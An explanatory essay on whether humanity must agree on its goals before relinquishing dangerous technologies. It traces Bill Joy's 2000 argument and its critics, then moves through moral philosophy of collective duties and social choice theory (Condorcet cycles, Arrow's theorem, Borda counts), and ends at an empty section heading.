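# Whether humanity must agree on its goals before it can govern dangerous technology

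## Bill Joy's argument and the objection that humanity cannot agree

A transformative technology is one that could change or end human life on a global scale. The usual examples are engineered pathogens, self-replicating machines and superhuman AI. Some people hold that a few of these are too dangerous to develop and favor relinquishment, which means deliberately not building a technology or not pursuing the knowledge that leads to it. One country can't achieve much by doing this alone, because a plague engineered elsewhere will still cross its borders. Proposals for relinquishment therefore raise an old question of political philosophy: must billions of people who want different things agree on their goals before they can govern a technology that threatens them all?

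Bill Joy raised the question in a long essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy was then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded, and had helped create Berkeley Unix and the Java programming language. Several well-known technology writers responded to the essay, and two of them challenged a single sentence in it about agreement.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

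Joy had raised the theme six months earlier in a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). He said that people had to discuss "what we want to become", because science was providing possibilities "but no useful limits".

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, begins with genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms) and robotics. He sets these technologies apart because their products can copy themselves. An engineered microbe, or a machine able to build more machines, can go on multiplying after its makers have lost control of it, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Misuse would also take fewer resources. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to require large programmes. Joy wrote of the new technologies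 that "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." A small group, or one person with a grudge, could then do damage that had once required a state.

Joy next considers living with the danger, either by leaving the Earth or by building shields. On leaving, he asks who would be responsible for the majority left behind, and whether the danger would follow the emigrants. On shields, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, which would defend it against dangerous replicators. Joy replies that immune systems sometimes attack their hosts, and that nothing could prevent this one from doing the same. He also rejects shields against genetic engineering and robotics, arguing that they would come too late and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the original threat. He gives this step only two sentences, although his whole argument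 needs it and vaccines are a familiar kind of shield.

Having set aside escape and defence, Joy concludes that relinquishment is the only realistic alternative. He cites the inspection system for biological weapons as a precedent and wants a similar system on a far larger scale, along with a code of conduct for scientists. He does not list what to give up; agreement on humanity's goals is supposed to determine that. If humanity could "agree, as a species, what we wanted, where we were headed, and why", he writes, the future would be much less dangerous, and people "might understand what we can and should relinquish". This report refers to that claim as Joy's conditional.

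In the next sentence he warns that otherwise it is easy to imagine an arms race over the three technologies, like the twentieth-century races over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He thinks this may be the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end once it starts. The conditional therefore involves two different problems, which Joy does not separate. One is knowing what to give up, and the other is getting everybody to give it up. People who want exactly the same thing can still fail at the second if each fears that the others will cheat. Joy also does not claim that people already agree. He remarks that a dialogue about common values would be more practical if humanity had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years.

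### The replies

Virginia Postrel, editor-at-large of a libertarian magazine, gave the bluntest answer, in Reason's *Joy, to the World*. She quotes the conditional and asks how more than six billion people "with their own plans and purposes" could agree on anything. Joy, she writes, pictures the world as a small technological elite and so assumes politics away. She finds it bizarre to rest sweeping policy on an if-then statement whose "if" is false. Since people cannot agree, they cannot understand what to relinquish. (Whether that last step is good logic is a separate matter from whether she is right about people.)

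Postrel also argues on practical grounds that enforcement would mean watching every garage and basement on the planet, when the authorities at the time could not find one alleged clinic bomber in the hills of North Carolina. She says China and India would pursue nanotechnology for the abundance it promises, even if it offered no weapons. She also makes two claims that go well beyond saying that people cannot agree. First, she thinks nobody who values their own purposes would enjoy a world run to a master plan, even if such a world were possible. This is close to the theme of her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which Toner (2025) applies to disputes over AI in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*. Second, she treats the lack of agreement as a reason to develop as much knowledge as possible, because people who cannot foresee every hazard need many ways to recover from one. She notes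 that the United States kept its Centers for Disease Control when it gave up biological weapons.

In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written for the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist think tank, the philosopher Max More argues that the world's six billion people "do not and will not agree" to give up technologies that promise them great benefits and military advantages. Many of them are poor or ill and need those benefits badly. He also argues that partial relinquishment is worse than none, because if only conscientious people hold back, the hateful and the power-hungry will have the technology to themselves.

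More's own views are also rather good evidence for Postrel's premise. He suspects that he and Joy differ over basic values as well as facts. He reads Joy as putting safety, stability and caution first, while his own priorities are relieving human suffering and transcending human limits. Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, More writes, that would not make it the most ethical choice for someone with his values, since he finds "mere survival" inadequate. For him, other goals can outweigh even survival, which might seem the one goal everyone shares. He does leave room for people to give up inherently dangerous methods voluntarily where a safer path exists.

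The inventor Ray Kurzweil is closer to Joy than his reputation as an optimist suggests. His forecasts had first alarmed Joy, and in *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) reports that he often ends up defending Joy against people who think the dangers fanciful. But he objects to abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology. He expects that if responsible people did so, the work would go underground, where terrorists and the like would have a monopoly on it, and that the firms and countries that gave it up would be committing economic suicide. He does accept "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists forgo any physical device able to copy itself in a natural environment. Kurzweil also mentions a ban on devices that carry their own instructions for self-copying. Under a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle,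 such devices would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, which would guard against unwanted copying.

It is unclear how far apart this leaves the two men, because Joy wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge" without saying exactly how much, and Kurzweil took him to mean broad fields. Kurzweil ends by urging people to use technology to advance human values "despite what often appears to be a lack of consensus" about what those values should be. Engineers, for instance, can adopt a rule against free-living replicators without settling where humanity is headed.

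John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had overlooked existing restraints on technology. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, recall the 1950s prediction of a nuclear power plant in every home. Environmentalists, protesters, concerned scientists, the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulators and treaties together drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power, without any single decision to stop it. Brown and Duguid (2001), in a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, add gas and coal producers, who shared few of the environmentalists' goals. In 1974, nuclear experts still expected some 4,000 American plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100 by then.

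Both versions leave room for planning. The first credits "planned, collective action" with forestalling the Y2K computer bug, and in the second Brown and Duguid call for new institutions and "difficult collective decision making". Their examples fit Joy's worry imperfectly. Opponents can contest a reactor's site and licence or discourage a seed company's customers, but Joy feared a person who needs no site, licence or customers. Brown and Duguid partly address this worry by noting that laboratories watch one another and that anything that replicates depends on surroundings people can alter. But the decades of protest that held back nuclear electricity left thousands of nuclear warheads in service, which suggests that such restraints do not reliably prevent the most dangerous use of a technology. Their confidence about robots also looks weaker now, because it rested partly on how badly machines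 then handled language and learning.

### What people might agree on

"Agree" has several meanings in these exchanges, and a small example helps to separate them. Twelve households share a bare concrete courtyard. Some want a garden, some a playground and some a car park.

If they talked it over and all came to want a place for children to play, they would have agreement on ends, because they would share the goal itself and not only a policy that happened to serve several goals. Without a shared goal, they may still agree on limits, which means ruling out certain acts or outcomes whatever else they want. For example, they may all accept that nobody stores petrol in the yard. Or they may agree on procedure, accepting that a vote will settle the matter and that the losers will live with the result.

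Now suppose the households do vote. Each ranks the three uses, and a fixed rule turns the twelve rankings into one choice, say the playground. This is preference aggregation, and it does not require agreement about the yard. The drivers still want a car park. Somebody has to choose the decision rule, which sets whose consent or how many votes a decision needs, perhaps seven households or all twelve. The default, which is what happens if the households make no collective decision, also matters. Here the concrete stays, so people who already park on it have little reason to hurry. If every household parks there because a space is handy, though all of them would prefer the yard clear, they have a collective action problem, as do the participants in Joy's arms race. Each does better by acting alone, although all would do better if all held back.

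Joy's conditional is about agreement on ends, and it is demanding because the words "and why" imply that people would share their reasons too. Postrel doubts that billions of people can agree on "anything", which would include limits and procedures, but her reason, that everyone has plans of their own, counts mainly against shared ends. The households have plans of their own and can still keep petrol out of the yard. Kurzweil's fine-grained rules are also limits. The pressures that slowed nuclear power didn't depend on a shared goal, although the regulators and treaties did depend on some acceptance of procedure.

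Joy himself later asked for less. In 2005 he and Kurzweil attacked the US health department's decision to publish the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 million people. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications. The two men disagreed about relinquishment and about whether people should merge with their machines, but both accepted this limit. Agreement between two technologists does not show that six billion people could agree, and the scientists who favoured publication thought that open data would help against future pandemics.

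His other proposals moved in the same direction. Joy told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he stood by everything in the essay, but he also said that centralized strategies do not work and that scientists have to police themselves. He had drafted a book of remedies but was withholding it because they did not satisfy him. He suggested to Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that insurance could make the risk of catastrophe part of the cost of doing business, so that companies would withdraw the most dangerous products. Companies would not have to share a vision of the future to respond to the premiums, but somebody would still have to make them buy the insurance. By then his venture-capital firm was putting $200 million into biodefence and pandemic preparation, which looks much like the shields he had dismissed in 2000. "We can't pick the future, but we can steer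 the future", he said in a talk that Peterson quotes in *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*.

The dispute leaves at least five positions open, and not all of them exclude one another.

1. Agreement is impossible, so Joy's argument fails. Postrel and More both start here.
2. A common goal is undesirable, even if people could reach one, because a single plan would crowd out everybody's own.
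3. People can reach agreement, although they have not done so yet. Joy hoped for this without saying how it would come about.
4. Agreement on limits is enough. People need to settle what to avoid and can go on disagreeing about the rest.
5. Lack of agreement is itself a reason to wait, since a species that does not know what it wants should be slow to take steps it cannot reverse. Postrel starts from the same disagreement and concludes that people should press on.

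## Whether an argument can stand when its "if" is false

Postrel's objection depends on a point of logic that has little to do with technology. Let A stand for "humanity agrees on what it wants, where it is headed and why", and B for "humanity can understand what to relinquish". Her reasoning then runs:

1. If A, then B.
2. Not A.
3. Therefore, not B.

Logicians call this denying the antecedent. It is invalid, which means both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. If the twelve households agreed to build a playground in their courtyard, they would see that nobody should store petrol there. They do not agree to build one, but they can still see that nobody should store petrol there.

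In her essay in Reason, Postrel introduces Joy's sentence by noting that if-then statements are a staple of computer programming. But when the "if" is false, a computer just skips the instruction after "then" and goes on to the next line, without carrying out the opposite instruction.

Postrel's argument becomes valid if the opening premise is "B *only* if A", and people do often say "if" when they mean "only if". A parent who says "you can go out if you tidy your room" usually means that a child with an untidy room stays in. Joy also said that he feared an arms race if there was no agreement, so he clearly thought that agreement mattered for safety. But this does not commit him to Postrel's conclusion that nobody can understand what to relinquish. He wrote that such a race was easy to imagine, not that it must happen, and his warning was about racing rather than understanding.

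Going by the grammar, Joy meant that agreement would be enough, or nearly enough, since he wrote only that people "might" understand. On that reading, his claim can be true even if its "if" is false, just as it can be true that a town would have flooded if the dam had burst, even though the dam held. But while people still disagree, nobody can use the claim to work out which technologies to give up, so anyone who wants a list of them needs another argument.

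If he instead meant that agreement is necessary, Postrel's conclusion follows at once, but the claim is hard to believe. Despite their differences, Joy and Kurzweil both wanted the 1918 influenza genome withheld, which shows that people can recognise a danger without first agreeing on what human life is for.

Joy may also have meant agreement as an ideal that humanity ought to work towards, which fits his regret that people had not gained more collective wisdom. If so, the fact that people disagree is no objection, just as the existence of liars is no objection to honesty. A critic would have to show that people cannot reach the ideal, or that steps towards it do harm.

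Postrel's complaint about resting "sweeping policy prescriptions" on a false "if" comes close to a better argument. If a policy works only when everybody goes along, it makes no sense to recommend it to people who won't. This argument is valid however one reads Joy's conditional. Its premises are that relinquishment protects people only if nearly everyone able to build the technology joins in, and that too few of them will. Postrel's remarks about searching every basement, and about China and India, support both premises.

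Postrel's repaired argument is a much stronger case against relinquishment, but it no longer has much to do with whether humanity knows what it wants. Relinquishment requires compliance, and people can comply without sharing any goals. One government might give up engineered pathogens out of fear, another for a trade deal, and a third because it cannot afford the laboratories.

### What people will not do and what they cannot do

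The repaired argument rests on a prediction about how people will behave. The philosopher David Estlund has argued for years that such predictions are weaker objections than they seem. In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) imagines somebody objecting that people will never live up to a demanding theory of justice, and he replies, "I never said they would." He grants that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but argues that an unlikely act can still be possible. For example, he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, though the chance that he will is close to zero.

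In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) also rejects appeals to human nature. He describes a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to do otherwise. Nobody would excuse Bill. The same plea would not excuse Nina, Kim or the rest of humanity, and the number of people making it does not strengthen anyone's case.

Joy's critics made different kinds of claims. In his essay for the Extropy Institute, More put the chances of global relinquishment at "practically zero", which is a claim about probability. Postrel wrote that people "can't" agree, which is a claim about ability. It is easy to refrain from building a self-replicating machine, but hard to get everyone to refrain, and that second task falls to a different agent. In Estlund's comparison, a school expects a teenager to arrive on time, and his parent protests that this is impossible because nothing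 will get him away from the mirror. But the school's requirement applies to the boy, who could easily be punctual. Postrel's picture of inspectors in every garage likewise shows that the inspectors' job would be hard, not that the garage owners would find it hard to comply.

Agreement on ends is different, because nobody can come to want something just by deciding to, and billions of people could hardly align their reasons by each making a small effort. Estlund's examples are nearly all acts, such as taking out the rubbish or not hiring one's relatives. So Postrel may well be right to say "can't" about agreement as demanding as Joy's, but wrong to say it about restraint.

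Estlund also limits his thesis to standards of justice and excludes practical proposals. He calls a plan with false premises about how people will act "unsound and sometimes dangerous". Joy was making a practical proposal, which he thought was the only realistic one. Estlund's argument can therefore be used to defend the judgement that humanity ought to agree and hold back, but not the advice to start holding back now.

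Estlund distinguishes "we should have certain institutions if people are good" from "people should be good and have those institutions". Only the second implies that people who are not good are at fault. Joy's claim is a conditional like the first, so it does not by itself imply that anyone is at fault for failing to agree.

A duty to do two things together also does not imply a duty to do each one on its own. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter illustrated this with Professor Procrastinate, who is asked to review a manuscript. He ought to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will not write it, and the delay will hurt other people, so he ought to decline. In Estlund's political version, Build and Comply, a society ought to build certain institutions and comply with them. If it is not going to comply, it arguably ought not to build them. The original duty remains,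 however. The professor ought to accept and write the review whether or not he declines, whereas his duty to decline would no longer apply if he were going to write it.

A worldwide system for inspecting biological laboratories could easily be a case of this kind. Perhaps humanity ought to set one up and obey it. But if half the members would sign and then cheat, the system might be worse than none, because the honest half would have relaxed its defenses.

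David Enoch, another philosopher, accepts most of this but thinks it misses what is distinctive about politics. In *Against Utopianism* (2018), he agrees that "I'm not gonna" does not excuse the person who has the duty. But politics always involves several agents, and one agent's expected failure can change what *another* ought to do. Suppose the professor has an assistant who decides which requests to accept. The professor's laziness does not excuse the professor, but it gives the assistant an excellent reason to decline. In declining, the assistant is not making the best of a failing of his own.

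Other people's failures can add duties as well as remove them. If a child is drowning in a pool and a lifeguard is on duty, a mediocre swimmer can perhaps stay on the side. If the swimmer knows that the lifeguard will not jump, he has to. On Enoch's view it makes no difference in itself whether the lifeguard is doing wrong. Her inaction is one more fact about the situation, like the depth of the water. (He confines the principle to the conduct of third parties, and allows that it may sometimes be wise to ignore an expected failure so as not to encourage more of them.)

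A state deciding whether to give up a dangerous line of research unilaterally might say "we would never stick to it" or "our rivals will do it anyway". The first is the professor's excuse, and it doesn't remove the duty. The second is the assistant's, and it may be a good one. Postrel mocks Joy for admiring the post-war proposal to give the United Nations a monopoly on nuclear weapons research, on the grounds that Stalin would never have accepted it. Both philosophers can be right about that case. Perhaps the Soviet Union ought to have accepted, and Washington still had to plan for a refusal.

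It is less clear what a state should do once it expects its rivals to go ahead. The state may be in the assistant's position and do best not to start. Or it may be in the swimmer's and have to do more, such as stockpiling vaccines, because others are doing less. The philosopher Liam Murphy has objected that it is unfair to expect anyone to give more to famine relief because others give too little. Enoch replies that the hungry person's need is just as great either way, and people threatened by a plague could say the same about their own need.

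I think the comparison with the depth of the water is weakest between states.

If every government treats the others' plans as fixed, each will build, and all the forecasts will come true, whereas a forecast about water does not change the water. Enoch calls agents "entangled" when one is part of another, as a state is part of humanity, and he offers no general formula for such cases. He also mentions a possible "weird" exception for duties that hold only while others do their part. If someone with such a duty announces that he will not perform it, the others may stop too, which would end his duty. This seems to be the normal situation in arms control between states.

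### Whether partial restraint is worse than none

More would tell a state in this position not to hold back, because he thought that partial relinquishment disarms the responsible. Even if universal restraint is best, partial restraint could be worse than none, and a well-known result in economics describes this kind of case.

In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of second best. An economy is Pareto efficient when no change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off, and efficiency requires several conditions to hold at once. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting the others need not be the best policy. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, illustrates this with an economy of apples, bananas and coconuts. Apples and bananas sell at what they cost to produce, but a monopolist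 charges $3 for coconuts that cost $1.50. Keeping the other two prices at cost may not be best, because the overpriced coconuts already push shoppers towards apples and bananas, and a tax on those might push some shoppers back to coconuts.

Suppose that any value *y* = *f*(*x*, *z*) is greatest when *x* = *x*\* and *z* = *z*\*. If *z*\* is out of reach, the best remaining choice need not keep *x* at *x*\*, and it need not put *z* as close as possible to *z*\*. But if the function is a sum, *g*(*x*) + *h*(*z*), then *x*\* is still the best choice of *x*, whatever the value of *z*. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, gives a model that can't be split this way. In it, a society's value is its equality multiplied by its freedom multiplied by its security, so the worth of a little more freedom depends on how much security people have.

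None of this proves that half-measures backfire, though Hammerton and Patra complain in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* that philosophers often cite the theorem as if it did. The theorem shows only that the option closest to the ideal is not necessarily the next best. Strictly, it does not cover More's case, because it assumes quantities that vary smoothly, and a state either signs a ban or does not.

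The question of whether the parts interact carries over. Hammerton and Patra adapt an example from Estlund. A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes needs a rub for one and drops for the other. If the pharmacy has run out of drops, the rub is still worth having. Another patient needs one pill for a heart condition and a second to control the first one's debilitating side effects. Taking only one may be a bad idea. Thresholds cause a similar problem. If a government adds $1,000 to a pension only when the saver pays in at least $1,000, then paying in $900 earns nothing extra.

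Accidents are like the examples of the ankle and the eyes. If ten laboratories each run an independent 1 per cent risk of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 9.6 per cent. Closing five of them cuts it to about 4.9 per cent, even if the other five keep running. Deliberate attacks, the subject of More's argument, may be more like the example of the heart pills, if people learn to stop a weapon by working on the technology behind it.

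The table below combines the two for a world with a careful bloc and a careless one. The numbers are invented and measure harm, so lower is better.

| Who holds back | Accidents | Attacks | Benefits lost | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocs | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the careful bloc | 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Neither bloc | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

Full restraint is best, no restraint is second, and partial restraint is worst. More argued for only one part of this ranking, that partial restraint is worse than none. When only the careful bloc holds back, it prevents 2 units of harm from accidents, but it suffers 4 more from attacks it can no longer stop and loses 1 in benefits. If only the careless bloc held back, which nobody expects, the total would be 3. Partial restraint is better than none only when the accidents prevented outweigh the defences and benefits lost.

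Several facts could reverse that order. For example, defence may not require the dangerous technology. If the careful bloc could defend itself equally well without it, attacks would stay at 4, and the total for partial restraint would fall to 8, below the total of 9 for no restraint. Postrel's own example suggests this is possible, since the United States gave up biological weapons but kept inoculating its troops. For biology, the main question is probably whether the faster work More wants on "decoding and deactivation" of engineered pathogens requires making such pathogens first.

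If the careless bloc mostly copies or steals its knowledge from the careful one, restraint by the careful bloc would cut off that supply, and attacks might fall to 3 instead of rising to 8. The careful bloc's example might also persuade others to join it, and the choice would then be between the bottom row and the top. And if More, thinking of the billions who are ill or hungry, put the benefits lost at 10 instead of 2, having no restraint would replace full restraint as the best option.

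A suggestion by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this seem somewhat less paradoxical. If we describe outcomes by the things that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better, then the best achievable outcome is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. Signatures on a treaty are not valuable in themselves. Partial restraint looks halfway to the ideal if we count signatures, but it is the row furthest from the ideal if we count harm.

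### Whether humanity can have duties

No government can choose the top row of that table, because each bloc can choose only whether to restrain itself. Yet Joy wrote of what "we" want "as a species", as though humanity could want and choose things as a person does. If nobody can choose universal restraint, it is unclear who fails when it does not happen.

Estlund also describes a patient who will die, though not painfully, unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Surgery without stitches would make the death agonising. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice should not cut, because nobody will stitch the wound, and Patch should not stitch, because there will be no wound. Still, many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient. Estlund sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that it is wrong if the patient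 is left to die, that every wrong violates some agent's obligation, and that no agent here violated an obligation.

An obvious reply is that Slice could have telephoned Patch. Governments can call each other too, and a single state can fulfil a duty to find out whether others would hold back. But the reply does not settle the case in which everyone has called and everyone has refused to hold back.

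Estlund's solution is to allow moral requirements that bind no agent. He calls them plural requirements. For the two blocs, such a requirement would have three parts:

- If the careful bloc holds back, the careless bloc is obligated to hold back.
- If the careless bloc holds back, the careful bloc is obligated to hold back.
- It ought to be the case that both hold back.

The last clause addresses the problem this section began with. When both blocs are building, the "if" in each of the other clauses is false, so neither bloc has an obligation, and without the last clause there would be nothing to criticise. But Estlund says only what its "ought" is not: it is neither an agent's obligation nor a plural requirement. He can say that things are not as they should be, but not what anyone should do about it. He accepts this, and compares the study of justice with higher mathematics and cosmology,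 which people value without expecting practical results.

Enoch draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the absence of an agent. He argues that when a judgement is addressed to nobody, there is nobody whose "I'm not gonna" one may ignore, so everyone's expected behaviour becomes relevant. If he is right and humanity is not an agent, Postrel's forecast of disagreement counts against the claim that humanity ought to agree. That seems correct for anyone designing a policy, but it is a less convincing reason to withdraw the criticism, because the patient's death is just as bad when it was predictable.

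The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith is stricter than Estlund about groups. She argues that people with no way of acting together are not an agent and cannot bear obligations as a group, so the duties fall on individuals and on organised bodies such as states. On this view, a group can become an agent by agreeing on a procedure, even if its members disagree about ends. Twelve households that merely share a courtyard have no obligations as a group. Once they have a vote and a treasurer, they can sign a contract and deserve blame for breaking it, even if some still want a garden and others a car park. Humanity has only fragments of such a procedure, and a complete one would need a rule for turning billions of conflicting rankings into a single decision.

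## Combining many people's rankings into one

Postrel and More started from the fact that people want different things. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, contains a more damaging argument. Even if a poll recorded without error how every person on Earth ranked the available policies, it might be impossible to say what humanity wanted, because the rankings might not combine into a consistent preference.

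Suppose governments are choosing among three policies for a dangerous technology, such as the engineering of new pathogens. They could ban it (B), license a few laboratories to work on it (L), or leave development open to everyone (O). Suppose also that the world's population falls into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban group | B | L | O |
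| Licence group | L | O | B |
| Open group | O | B | L |

Each ranking makes sense on its own. The ban group fears the technology and wants as little of it as possible. The licence group likes supervised research best, but would rather have unsupervised research than lose the cures. The open group distrusts monopolies and expects licensing to give a few governments and firms control of the technology, so it wants everybody to have it or, failing that, nobody.

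Now let everyone vote on the policies two at a time:

- B against L: the ban group and the open group prefer a ban, so B wins by two to one.
- L against O: the ban group and the licence group prefer licensing, so L wins by two to one.
- O against B: the licence group and the open group prefer open development, so O wins by two to one.

Every individual has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever policy the world adopts, two thirds of its people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this pattern in 1785, and it is now called a Condorcet cycle.

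The person who sets the order of voting can exploit a cycle, because the policy held back until the last vote always wins, even though every vote is a fair majority vote. If the first vote is between L and O, L wins and then loses to B. If it is between B and L, B wins and then loses to O. If it is between O and B, O wins and then loses to L.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem in this example extends far beyond voting on pairs. Earlier writers had tested voting rules one at a time. Arrow instead listed some conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet, and asked which rules met them.

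His theorem covers any rule that takes everybody's ranking and returns one collective ranking. It assumes at least three options and a finite number of people, with at least two of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
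2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties. It compares every pair of options, and if *x* is at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then *x* is at least as high as *z*. This excludes cycles.
3. Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y*.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*. If people change their minds about *z* alone, the order of *x* and *y* stays the same.
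5. Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everybody else prefers.

Majority voting on pairs meets every condition except social ordering.

A common proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, for any two options *x* and *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y* whenever all the group's members strictly prefer *x* to *y*, whatever outsiders think. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. The proof shows in two steps that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

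The first step shows that if a group gets its way on one pair of policies when everyone else disagrees, it can get its way on every pair. Suppose a group gets B ranked over L when everyone outside it prefers L to B. Let all its members rank the policies B, L, O, while everyone outside puts L above both B and O. The collective ranking then puts B above L because the group gets its way, and L above O because everybody prefers L to O. It must therefore put B above O. But we assumed nothing about how outsiders compare B with O, and by independence nobody's opinion of L can affect the collective order of those two. So the group gets B over O whatever outsiders think. Similar arguments cover every other pair, which makes the group decisive.

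For the second step, take any decisive group with two or more members and split it into two parts. Give one part the ban group's ranking (B, L, O) and the other part the licence group's (L, O, B). Anyone outside gets the open group's ranking (O, B, L). Both parts prefer L to O, so L ranks above O. There are then two possibilities:

- B ranks above O. Only the part with the ban group's ranking prefers B to O, so that part has got its way against everyone else.
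- B does not rank above O. Since L is above O, L must also be above B. Only the part with the licence group's ranking prefers L to B, so that part has got its way against everyone else.

Either way, one part gets its way on a pair of options, so by the first step it is decisive. We can keep splitting the decisive part in the same way. Because the number of people is finite, we eventually reach a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator. The proof uses the same three rankings that made the majority's preferences circular.

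The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that, given Arrow's result, the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. If he was right, Joy's phrase "what we wanted" describes nothing, except in the rare case where people already agree. That would have been a better argument for Postrel than the one she used.

### Steering the vote and voting insincerely

Real policies also differ in more than one respect. A treaty on pathogens could vary in how strict it is, who inspects the laboratories and who pays. Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that when options vary along several dimensions, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any option to any other. Someone who controls the agenda could therefore bring about almost any outcome. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, note that a stable outcome would require the voters'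 ideal policies to balance symmetrically around a centre, which is very unlikely in a large electorate.

Voters can manipulate the outcome too. Suppose a rule always picks one winner, accepts any rankings, and allows at least three different options to win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such a rule is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by submitting a false ranking. For example, the three groups could each act as a single voter and choose between B and L first, then between the winner and O. If everyone votes honestly, B wins the first round and then loses to O, the ban group's worst option. If the ban group votes for L in the first round instead, L wins and then beats O.

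Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, reportedly answered a complaint of this kind by saying that his voting scheme was meant for honest people. In the fifteenth century, Nicholas of Cusa had advised voters to swear an oath and strip themselves of all sins before using much the same scheme. It would be hard to get governments negotiating over weapons to vote that honestly. Still, the ban group's false vote does little harm, because the group really does prefer the compromise it supports to open development. Insincere voting is a serious problem if ballots are meant to show what humanity wants, but a smaller one if they only need to produce a tolerable decision.

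### When the options line up

To get around Arrow's theorem, we have to drop one of the five conditions or use more information than rankings contain. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black found one of the most useful ways to do this, dropping unrestricted domain.

Suppose the open group ranks the policies O, L, B instead of O, B, L. It still likes open development best, but it now prefers licensing to a ban. L beats B with the votes of the licence and open groups, and beats O with the votes of the ban and licence groups. O also beats B, so the majority's ranking is L, O, B, and there is no longer a cycle.

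No group has changed its first choice, and the groups are no closer to agreeing on goals. But all three now rank the policies as though they differed only in strictness. When the policies are lined up in that order, B, L, O, each group has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Black proved that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the winner is the favourite of the voter in the middle.

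No such line exists for the original rankings, as Morreau (2025) invites readers to check in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Each policy is some group's last choice, so whichever one we put in the middle, some group will like it less than the policies on both sides. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that a weaker condition also prevents cycles. For instance, it is enough if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks last. After the open group changes its mind, nobody ranks licensing last.

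This works only if people see the question in a similar way, and how far discussion can bring that about is an open empirical question. The open group ranked licensing last because it cared about who would control the technology, as well as how much of it there would be. Placing the options on a line from strict to loose leaves out that concern, so anyone who persuades the world that the dispute is purely about strictness has already settled part of it.

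A simpler way to avoid the problem is to offer only two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and makes a tied or leading option win if voters shift towards it. But somebody has to choose the two options, and that choice can change the result. In the original example, a ban would win a referendum against licensing but lose one against open development.

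### Counting places on the ballot

Independence looks like the most technical of Arrow's conditions, and most familiar ways of ranking three or more options on a ballot violate it, including Borda's. With four options, his scheme gives four points to a voter's first choice, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last, and the option with the most points wins.

If a fourth policy, M, which is licensing with unnecessary paperwork, is added and all three groups rank it last, B, L and O tie on 9 points each. If all three groups instead rank M immediately below L, then L scores 9, B scores 8 and O scores 7. Licensing now wins outright, even though no group has changed how it ranks B, L and O relative to each other. A delegation that favoured licensing would therefore have a reason to propose several inferior versions of it.

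Developers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they train a model on many people's judgments. They commonly ask people which of two answers is better, fit a scoring model to the replies, and train the AI to give answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under idealised conditions the standard scoring method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. The method tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, and near-copies of an answer can change the scores, much as M did. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that collective choices arise at every stage of development, starting with whether to build a system at all, and that a democratic process should decide how much weight each group's preferences carry.

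### Measuring how much people care

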